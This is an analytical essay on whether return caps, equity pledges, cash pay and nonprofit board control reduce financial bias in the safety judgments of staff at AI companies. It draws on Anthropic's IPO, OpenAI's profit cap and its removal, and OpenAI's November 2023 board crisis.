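# Capped profits, equity pledges and nonprofit control as checks on financial bias in AI companies

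## How a financial stake can bend judgment, and where a check can act

Companies that build advanced AI systems also judge whether those systems are safe enough to release, and the people who make that judgment usually own part of the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both say they exist to benefit humanity and have adopted unusual legal and financial arrangements to back that up. Some of these arrangements limit what investors can earn. Others let a nonprofit or a trust choose the company's directors, or commit founders to giving away most of their shares. Critics have proposed going further and paying safety staff in cash.

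The question here is whether capped profits, equity pledges and nonprofit control reduce financial bias, which is the distortion of a person's sincere judgment by what they stand to gain or lose financially. These devices can also do good in other ways. For example, a founder who gives billions to charity helps people whether or not the founder's views on AI risk change.

### How staff come to own part of the company

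Equity is an ownership share in a company, or a right to one. AI companies mostly grant it to staff as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. If the share is worth more by then, the holder gains the difference. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually staying at the company long enough.

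Employees of some AI companies now hold very large financial stakes in their employers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees then held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. New investors paid $83 a share, so the average option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The typical employee holds less than that average because early hires hold so much of the total. Cameron cites one estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, which leaves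 nearly half the company below that amount. At OpenAI, stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026).

Employees receive their equity in stages, a process called vesting. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the standard startup schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff", so someone who leaves in month eleven gets nothing. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December. Fortune (2025) reported that the stated aim was to let new hires take risks without fear of being let go before their first shares vested. That fear matters for safety work too. Ending the cliff removes the harshest version of the threat, but a reviewer dismissed over an unwelcome report still loses any unvested equity.

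What a share is worth depends on the company's valuation, the price put on the whole company. For a private company, investors set it when they negotiate a funding round. For a listed company, the stock market sets it every trading day: the share price times the number of shares. (Reports of Anthropic's valuation differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because some count shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The percentage changes that matter below come out nearly the same either way.)

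To sell their shares, staff of a private company mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which an investor or the company offers to buy them at a set price. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024), SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought shares from about 400 current and former OpenAI employees in late 2024 at $210 a share, with a limit of $10 million each. Anthropic arranged a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to TechBriefly (2026). Nine months later the IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who sold shares in February missed most of that rise on them, and no longer had a financial interest, through those shares, in whether it happened.

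After a listing, lock-up agreements temporarily restrict share sales. Fore reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so more than half stays locked for longer. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company releases further blocks of shares roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, over about a year. Even after the lock-up ends, most employees of listed companies can sell only in windows after earnings reports, or through plans that fix the timing, amount and price in advance. Anthropic considered making such plans compulsory for staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*.

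US law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have. A safety reviewer who has just found something alarming in an unreleased model may well hold such information. In that case, the reviewer cannot sell shares before reporting the problem and must bear any resulting loss, despite being among the people best placed to foresee it.

A reviewer who holds equity can lose money by reporting that a model is not safe to release. The company may delay the launch or restrict the product, and customers may go elsewhere in the meantime. If expected revenue falls, investors pay less for the shares. Sometimes the finding instead saves the company money by catching a fault that would have led to lawsuits or a ban. But shareholders bear only part of the damage a dangerous model could do. Anthropic points out in its account of its own governance that members of the public who have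 no contract with the company cannot charge it for the risks it puts on them. A shareholder also cannot lose more than the shares are worth, however bad the accident. A reviewer with equity therefore has a financial reason to be cautious about harms that would hurt the company, but little or none to be cautious about harms that would fall on everyone else.

### Three effects that look alike from outside

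Suppose a new model does something worrying in 3 of 200 test runs. The behavior might be a real tendency or an artifact of how the engineers built the test. The reviewer writes "probably an artifact," and the launch goes ahead. Financial interests could have led to that conclusion in at least three ways.

One is financial bias in the strict sense. The reviewer looks a little harder for flaws in the test than in the model, finds some, and comes to sincerely believe the reassuring reading of the result.

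Another is knowing self-interest. The reviewer thinks the problem is real and writes "artifact" anyway, because the shares vest in March.

Selection affects judgment before anyone runs a test. People who already think that such problems are usually artifacts, or that their company is the right one to build powerful AI, are more likely to apply for the job and stay in it. A reviewer with those beliefs would have written the same sentence without owning any shares.

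Commentators often use "conflict of interest" to cover lying, sincere drift in judgment, and the convictions people bring to the job, although these respond to different remedies. Audits and whistleblower protection can catch or deter a reviewer who is lying, but they do much less about a sincere one, who has no hidden opinion to expose. Changing how a company pays its reviewers should reduce both lying and sincere drift, but it affects the convictions people bring with them only if different pay attracts different applicants.

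Anthropic's hiring shows how easily a remedy can address the wrong effect of a financial stake. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that interviewers there ask candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace forum of having answered honestly that this would not be a happy outcome. The question may screen out some people who would knowingly put money first, or at least those who admit it. But it doesn't test for financial bias, because a person can sincerely give a selfless answer and still, two years and several million dollars later, find the reassuring reading of a test result a bit more persuasive than it should be.

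### An experiment that isolates the sincere effect

A sincerely biased judgment and a dishonest one produce the same report, so evidence of sincere bias has to come from a setting where the two can be separated. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that does this. Participants acted as advisers and recommended one of two investments to a client, earning a commission that depended on which one they recommended. The experimenters varied only when the advisers learned about the commission. Some learned about it before evaluating the investments, and others learned about it after evaluating them privately but before making a recommendation.

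Advisers who learned about the commission before looking at the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards, even though every adviser knew about it when making a recommendation. If biased advice came only from people knowingly taking the commission, the order should have made no difference, because by then both groups faced the same temptation. But advisers who learned about the commission first could let it shape their opinion and then recommend what they believed, while those who had already formed an opinion could earn it only by knowingly going against that opinion.

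Gneezy and colleagues also found that early knowledge of the commission changed what advisers believed about the investments, which is consistent with self-deception. Advisers still gave biased advice when they had only a weak justification for it, but stopped when the experimenters removed every justification. In an account from Carnegie Mellon University, Silvia Saccardo, one of the researchers, suggested telling advisers about their commission later and leaving less room for ambiguity in the judgment. She read the results as a sign that "people have a moral cost for behaving unethically," which self-deception would help them avoid.

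AI staff are always in the position of the advisers who knew about their incentive first. Employees learn about their equity in the offer letter, long before they see any test results, and no company can hide it until the evaluation is over. Judging the risk of a new AI system also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, which is the condition under which the bias survived. Writing down before testing which results will count as a failure could therefore be a partial remedy, and it would need no change in pay.

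We cannot infer from the experiment how large the effect is inside an AI company. An adviser's commission depended directly on the recommendation, whereas a safety reviewer's gain depends on what managers, customers and investors do next, which may weaken the bias. Reviewers also work in teams, where a colleague can object, and they are exposed to the consequences of the system they approve, while the advisers had no stake in the client's results. But the sums in AI are far larger than any laboratory would pay, and the pressure lasts for years. The experiment could not show whether bias grows in proportion to the money or levels off early. It does establish that the mechanism exists in ordinary people who want to think of themselves as honest. That seems reason enough to take it seriously at AI companies, but not to conclude that any particular safety judgment is wrong.

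### The marginal stake

Being rich is not the same as having a reason to bend. Someone who sold every share last year for $50 million has nothing riding on the next launch. What matters is the marginal stake: how much a person gains or loses when the company's value changes by a given amount. For someone who holds ordinary shares the arithmetic is short:

loss = value of equity held × percentage fall in the company's value

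A reviewer who holds $3 million of equity would lose $300,000 if their finding delayed a launch and the delay cut the company's value by 10 percent. Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers, so the loss would be most of a year's salary at the lower end. An employee with the average Anthropic holding of $44 million would lose $4.4 million. Selling the 10 percent allowed on the first trading day would have reduced that loss only to about $4 million.

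A 10 percent fall is a realistic assumption. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Cameron, and at $88.30 the next, according to MarketWatch. That drop of about 9 percent would have cost the same reviewer some $270,000. The reviewer would be choosing the 10 percent fall, unlike a market swing, so it could still affect their judgment even if they had grown used to such swings.

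The expected loss is $300,000 only if the finding is certain to cause the delay. If it raises the chance of a delay by just 20 percentage points, the expected loss is $60,000. But if launching on time carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that would halve the company's value, and the delay removes that chance, the delay also gives the reviewer's shares an expected gain of 1 percent, or $30,000. The net loss from a certain delay is then $270,000. Harm to outsiders enters this calculation only if it hurts the company through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers.

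Options can make the pull stronger for recent hires. If the share price falls 10 percent from $83, each share loses $8.30. An early employee who can buy at $2.91 loses about a tenth of the option's value, much as a shareholder would. A newer colleague whose purchase price is $75 could have made $8 a share before the fall but would make nothing after it. The fall wipes out the newer colleague's entire gain on paper, though that colleague probably has fewer dollars at risk in total.

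### Where a check can act

A company or regulator can try to reduce a financial stake's influence on judgment in four ways. It can limit the size of the gain, change who receives it, change who has the power to decide, or change how the person making the judgment is paid.

A return cap limits what an investor or employee can receive and sends anything above the limit to someone else. With a $10 million cap, the reviewer is well below the limit and still loses the full $300,000. The cap matters only once the equity would be worth more than the limit. If the reviewer's equity would be worth $12 million without the cap, a 10 percent fall would reduce that to $10.8 million. The reviewer would collect $10 million in either case, so the marginal stake would be zero.

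Giving equity away changes who receives the gain. If the reviewer has irrevocably given 80 percent of the shares to charity, the reviewer's personal loss drops to $60,000. The charity would lose the other $240,000, and the more the reviewer cares about the charity, the more that loss could still affect their judgment.

Moving the power to decide gives someone else the final say but leaves the reviewer's $300,000 unchanged. In an ordinary corporation, the board of directors has the final say, and Anthropic explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Companies also often pay directors in stock. A public benefit corporation loosens this tie to stockholders a little. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, adds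 that directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This lets a board put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but it doesn't reduce anyone's financial stake. Anthropic concedes that the legal form by itself neither makes directors answerable to the public nor aligns their incentives with the public's interests.

Separating votes from money on paper also does little to reduce financial bias when the people casting the votes own equity. Anthropic created a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and, according to the prospectus, no "economic rights." The company's seven co-founders control that share. They also own ordinary equity, which Fore valued at about $19.9 billion each at the IPO price, so a 10 percent fall in value would cost each of them around $2 billion before any giving.

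Paying the reviewer in cash, or in another form that does not change with the valuation, reduces the reviewer's $300,000 to zero if they hold no other shares. It does not change the financial stake of the executive who reads the report.

So the test for each device is whether it changes the marginal stake of the people whose judgment counts. At an AI company, they include those who run the tests, those who decide what counts as a failure, and those who can launch despite one. A cap that looks strict can leave their marginal stake unchanged for years. A board with no shares can still depend on reports from staff who hold millions of dollars in shares, and reviewers paid in cash can hand their findings to executives who hold billions.

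## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donors, who could not expect a share of any profit. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) later put its cash donations at $137 million. The company needed investors, who wanted a return, so it promised them one with an upper limit.

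### The terms

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a profit-making subsidiary, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the company and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), all the limited partners signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

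Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, set as a multiple of their investment. The investor would receive a share of the company's payouts until reaching that maximum, and any further payouts on that share would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, a limit OpenAI said matched the risk they were taking. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

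Members of the public could not invest. A list of early investors emerged in 2026 during a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. It includes the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a foundation belonging to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, which invested $50 million each, and the University of Michigan, which invested $20 million. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* gives the university's stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion and treats that as its current worth. But $2 billion is exactly 100 times $20 million, so it is more likely the most that Michigan could collect under the cap.

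Later investors had different caps, which are only partly known. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019). *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), a law article about such caps and similar structures, reports press rumors that Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now," apparently meaning the cap for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements on the subject. A single-digit cap is consistent with a memo that Microsoft's president sent to its board in January 2023. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion of investment, or about seven times the money, according to GeekWire's coverage of the Musk trial.

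Microsoft's memo also helps confirm a change that OpenAI had not announced. The forum post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. A footnote in the memo described a 20 percent annual increase starting that year, enough to roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. The Economist applied the increase to the first-round cap of 100 times the investment. If that was right, the cap would have reached about 250 times after five increases and about 620 times after ten.

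Employees got "profit participation units" instead of shares, according to Sherwood News. These were rights to part of the company's future profits, and the 2019 announcement applied the cap to them too. Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, described a limit of ten times a unit's original value, so a grant originally worth $2 million could pay at most $20 million. Some employees sold units to investors in a tender offer instead of waiting for OpenAI to distribute profits, Victor and Woo report in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*.

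The effect of a tenfold limit depends on when an employee joined. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's valuation had doubled in a year to $157 billion. If the price of a unit follows the valuation, a unit granted at that valuation would reach its limit when the company was worth $1.57 trillion, and one granted a year earlier would reach it at about $785 billion. A unit granted when the company was worth $1 billion would have reached it at $10 billion.

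### What the cap changes for an investor

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1 percent of the company. This was the price in Khosla's case, since Fortune (2026) reports that its $50 million bought 5 percent. The arithmetic, ignoring the dilution that later share sales cause, is:

maximum return = $10 million × 100 = $1 billion

payouts needed to reach it = $1 billion ÷ 1 percent = $100 billion

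The table shows what the investor gains if the total that the company will eventually pay out grows by 10 percent.

| Growth in total payouts | Gain without a cap | Gain with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion to $22 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $95 billion to $104.5 billion | $95 million | $50 million |
| $200 billion to $220 billion | $200 million | $0 |

The cap does not change what the investor gains when the company grows from $20 billion to $22 billion, but above $100 billion the investor gains nothing from further growth. An annual increase in the cap partly undoes this. At $110 billion in payouts, the investor has already reached the $1 billion limit. Once the limit rises to $1.2 billion, the investor's claim is worth $1.1 billion, and each additional $1 billion in payouts adds $10 million to it.

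The table assumes everyone knows what the company will pay out, but a real valuation averages over many possible futures. Suppose the company has a 2 percent chance of paying out $1 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. It is worth $20 billion on average, the same as in the first row. If a successful launch raises the chance to 2.2 percent, the company is worth $22 billion. An investor without a cap gains $20 million, as before. The capped investor can receive at most $1 billion, so that claim gains only $2 million, rising from $20 million to $22 million.

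So a cap can cut the marginal stake by nine-tenths long before the company is worth $100 billion, if most of the company's value lies in a small chance of enormous success. OpenAI's founders saw the company that way in 2019, writing that if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. For a company whose value comes from steadily growing subscriptions, the first row of the table is the better guide.

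### Does a cap make judgment less biased?

OpenAI wanted the cap to spread the wealth from AGI, but Weiss points out that OpenAI also said it was meant to encourage investors and employees to balance commerce with safety, "rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization." In Weiss's reconstruction of the reasoning, most people will give up some personal gain to protect society, but a large enough prize can overwhelm that willingness. This works as an argument about bias only if bias grows with the possible gain, the cap removes the largest gains, and the most dangerous decisions come when those gains are within reach.

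Experiments on lying give mixed support to the idea that larger rewards make people more dishonest. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* (2019). In one common design, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Experimenters cannot identify individual liars, but they can see when a group reports too many sixes. Reward size was among the factors associated with dishonesty, although results differed partly by type of task. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond pooled 90 studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019) and found that raising the reward from a few cents to as much as $50 hardly changed how much people exaggerated.

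Both reviews measure dishonesty rather than sincere bias, because participants who misreport a die roll know what they rolled. Sincere bias might respond to money more or less strongly than lying does. It plausibly grows with the stakes, but experiments with such small prizes can't show whether it keeps growing in the range where OpenAI's cap applied. If it levels off at a few million dollars, a person who can make $1 billion is about as biased as one who can make $10 billion.

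A cap limits only what an investor collects directly from the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he also wanted to secure access to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire. Weiss doubts that caps have much influence on investors with strategic aims like this, and cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital arms in which only 11 percent ranked financial returns above strategic aims. Deals that involved corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the capital that generative AI startups raised in 2023. Individuals can also benefit through other companies. Weiss notes reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman held an interest, including the fusion startup Helion.

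A cap also works only if people believe it will last. An investor who expects the company to lift the limit has almost as much reason to want growth as one who never had a limit. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes." By late 2024 its investors had more reason to expect this. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. From then on the cap was still formally in force, but it may no longer have limited the returns that investors hoped for.

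Altman once said that a company that succeeded in building AGI could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe," roughly everything humanity could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should have that. If releasing such a system is the most dangerous decision OpenAI will ever make, it is also the one from which an uncapped investor could gain the most. In that case, a $1 billion limit removes nearly all of that gain.

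But when that decision came, the investor would probably not yet have received the first billion. OpenAI loses about $14 billion a year, according to The Next Web, so it has no profits to distribute. Worrying decisions also come well before AGI. Not for Private Gain, a 2025 open letter by legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees opposing the company's restructuring, cites reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule. The cap was in force at the time. Money may not have caused the rush, but if it did, the cap was too high or too distant to prevent it.

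When a person's holding is worth about as much as the cap, the cap can even give them a financial reason to oppose safety measures that would pay for themselves on average. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, whose managers propose a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average. An owner whose return is capped at $50 million gains nothing in the good case and loses $5 million in the bad one, for an average loss of $2.5 million. With a $5 million cap, the owner would be financially indifferent, and a $500 million cap would not affect the owner's incentives.

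The same owner would also oppose a reckless product launch with the same odds. A cap close to the current value makes an owner wary of every gamble, but whether this caution improves safety depends on which choices the owner sees as gambles. In a race with competitors, releasing on schedule may seem safer for the company's value than delaying.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that exchanged the capped profit rights for ordinary shares. Every holder now owns the same type of stock and shares proportionally in the company's growth, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which does not mention the old caps. Weiss says only that the wording could suggest a rollback of the caps, and quotes a November 2025 update from the organizers of *Not for Private Gain* complaining that OpenAI "has not disclosed the details of the current profit caps."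 But a share that grows in proportion to the company has no ceiling, and GeekWire reports that the deal removed Microsoft's caps entirely.

OpenAI's main reason for removing the cap was the need to raise more money. In December 2024 it said that developing AI would take far more capital than it had imagined and that, at this scale, investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." In a court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI said that competitors could offer recruits ordinary shares, and that some investors had insisted on a right to take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said more capital would also make mergers and acquisitions easier. If the cap did keep OpenAI from raising enough, keeping it might have left the nonprofit in control of a company that no longer mattered much.

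Altman also told employees, in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort," but not with many strong AI companies. Competition should limit what any one of them can earn, which would make returns above 100 times the investment less likely and the cap less valuable to the public. OpenAI's chair added in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." It now owns 26 percent of the company outright, whereas under the old terms it would have received nothing from an investor's share until that investor had reached the cap.

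*Not for Private Gain* was published in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control as well as remove the cap, but its objections to removing the cap also apply to the final deal. It warned of a "massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. It noted that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the caps were among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and asked why they had become obstacles by September 2024. It answered the argument that OpenAI needed to compete by saying that the structure was meant to put the company at a competitive disadvantage, since its charitable purpose is for AGI to benefit everyone, whether or not OpenAI builds it.

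The investors' behavior seems to count against Altman's argument. If competition had made enormous returns unlikely, a cap on them should have cost investors little, and they would have had no strong reason to demand its removal. Weiss similarly takes the pressure from investors as a sign that the cap was low enough to matter. But later investors had lower caps, and they could have objected to those without expecting anything like the windfall that OpenAI's founders had in mind. For example, someone who bought in at a valuation of $157 billion with a cap of five times would reach it at $785 billion, and The Next Web reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026.

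The nonprofit still has a special claim on very large gains through a warrant, which is a right to receive shares later. It will get more equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would reduce the other shareholders' percentage of the company, but unlike the cap, it wouldn't limit how much any of them can make.

Removing the cap probably changed incentives most for the earliest investors. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, the 1 percent stake held by the investor in the example would be worth $5 billion without the cap. Even if later funding rounds had diluted that stake to 0.2 percent, it would have been worth $1 billion, the maximum allowed in 2019. Such an investor now benefits from all further growth, which would have added little to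 their return under the old terms.

Recent hires' units were still far below a tenfold limit when the recapitalization removed the cap. Units that a safety reviewer received when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, for example, had roughly tripled in value by then. If the reviewer's equity was worth $3 million, a finding that cut the company's value by 10 percent would have cost the reviewer about $300,000, whether it came the day before the cap disappeared or the day after.

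## Nonprofit control of OpenAI and the board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI limited how much people could earn from it by capping returns. As a second check, it gave the final say to a board on which most members had no financial stake in the company. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him had lost their seats.

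### What the board controlled

Nonprofit control means that a nonprofit chooses and can remove the people who direct a for-profit company. OpenAI's form of it was unusually direct from 2019 to 2025 because the nonprofit's own board was also in charge of the business. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, as of September 2025 the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit business.

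Directors of an ordinary company owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission of safe AGI that benefits everyone. Weiss notes that this applied to directors who worked at the company as well as to outsiders. The difference matters most when someone offers a lot of money. In February 2025 a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. As Fortune (2025) explains, the directors had no obligation to take the best price, which made it easier to refuse.

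Under the rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors then on the board. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay out profits.

The board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no power to remove directors. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws reportedly let the directors alone appoint and remove one another, though Weiss says it is unclear how long those provisions stayed in force. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Most directors had no financial stake in that decision, but it could have cost Microsoft, the largest investor, a great deal of money because its licenses to OpenAI's technology did not extend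 to AGI.

These rules left gaps. The announcement did not specify who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict. Reid Hoffman, whose foundation had invested, sat on the board as an outside director. A foundation's profits do not make its founder richer, but a director who founded one may still want it to profit.

Control is different from both ownership and advice. OpenAI's investors and employees owned rights to its profits but could not vote the directors out, and most of the directors owned nothing in the company they ran. For a time Microsoft had a nonvoting observer at board meetings. A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain pointed out that someone can hold most of the votes in a company without owning most of its shares. OpenAI's nonprofit had more control than a majority of votes would give it, because a controlling shareholder chooses directors but does not manage the business.

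### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board.

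Until that day the board had six members. Three were outsiders without equity: Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research center. For a majority, they needed the vote of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had a stake, worth about $5 billion by November 2025 according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If the directors had treated the firing as a conflict between investors and the mission, the 2019 rule would have barred Sutskever from voting, and the three outsiders would have been a majority of those who could vote.

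Sworn testimony in the Musk lawsuit revealed more of the reasons in 2026. The judge later dismissed the suit, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

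Murati had helped persuade the directors but did not defend their decision. thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the firing, and that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling the staff so. Murati instead tried to bring Altman back. On November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the week.

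Microsoft then announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Three days after the firing, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever "deeply" regretted taking part and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

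OpenAI's employees had a large financial stake in the outcome. Press reports at the time described a forthcoming sale of employees' holdings, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a law-school blog post, gives a consistent range of $80 billion to $90 billion. If the company had collapsed, an employee with $3 million of profit participation units would have lost all of it. Even if only the sale had been canceled, employees would have lost their nearest chance to cash in some of their units. The return cap did not reduce this risk. Weiss reports that some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero.

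On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman had "hand-picked" the new directors with Microsoft's approval. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general asking whether the business now effectively controlled the nonprofit that was supposed to control it.

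Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

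OpenAI did not release the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board when Altman returned, so they had some reason to prefer a conclusion that left the settlement in place. Even so, the findings are not especially flattering to either side.

WilmerHale also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The directors had lost trust in the chief executive and were not deciding whether to release a dangerous model, so the crisis provides only limited evidence about financial bias. It tested whether a mostly disinterested board could enforce its decision, not whether such a board judges danger more accurately. However, a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it will have trouble judging danger.

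### Why the staff sided with Altman

Employees may have forced the board, which held little equity, to reverse Altman's firing in order to protect their own equity. The timing fits, since they were about to sell and the firing put the sale in doubt. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force," and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its commitments. Being irreplaceable gave the staff the power to reverse the decision, but they could have used that power for reasons other than money.

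Some facts fit the financial explanation less well. Sutskever had a very large stake and voted to remove Altman anyway. Carrying out the threat to quit would also have destroyed much of the value of the employees' own units, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put even vested equity at risk. But employees who expected the board to give in could sign the letter to protect their equity without expecting to have to quit, and Microsoft's job offer reduced what they stood to lose if they were wrong.

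The board may also have explained its decision so badly that it would have lost even if the staff had held no equity. Employees had only one vague sentence about candor to go on, while the evidence Sutskever had spent a year gathering stayed private. People on ordinary salaries would still have feared for their jobs and projects, and would have been no better able to check whether the board was right. WilmerHale's findings about the rushed process support this reading.

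A fuller explanation of Altman's firing might not have been enough, since Murati knew about the concerns firsthand and still wanted him back. According to Toner, Murati had been willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself, but testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." If Toner was right, the board could have done better by securing the public support of one or two senior people before it acted.

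Others who took part described their motive as loyalty to the company or its mission. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). ABC7 News quotes him as saying in the same testimony that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." He had turned down a salary of $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, so it would be unfair to assume that money explains everything he did.

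But people can be sincere and financially biased at once, like the advisers in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, so their own accounts cannot settle the question. An employee with $3 million of units may find it easy to believe that the mission depends on the company's survival. That belief could be correct, and the employee could have held it without owning any units.

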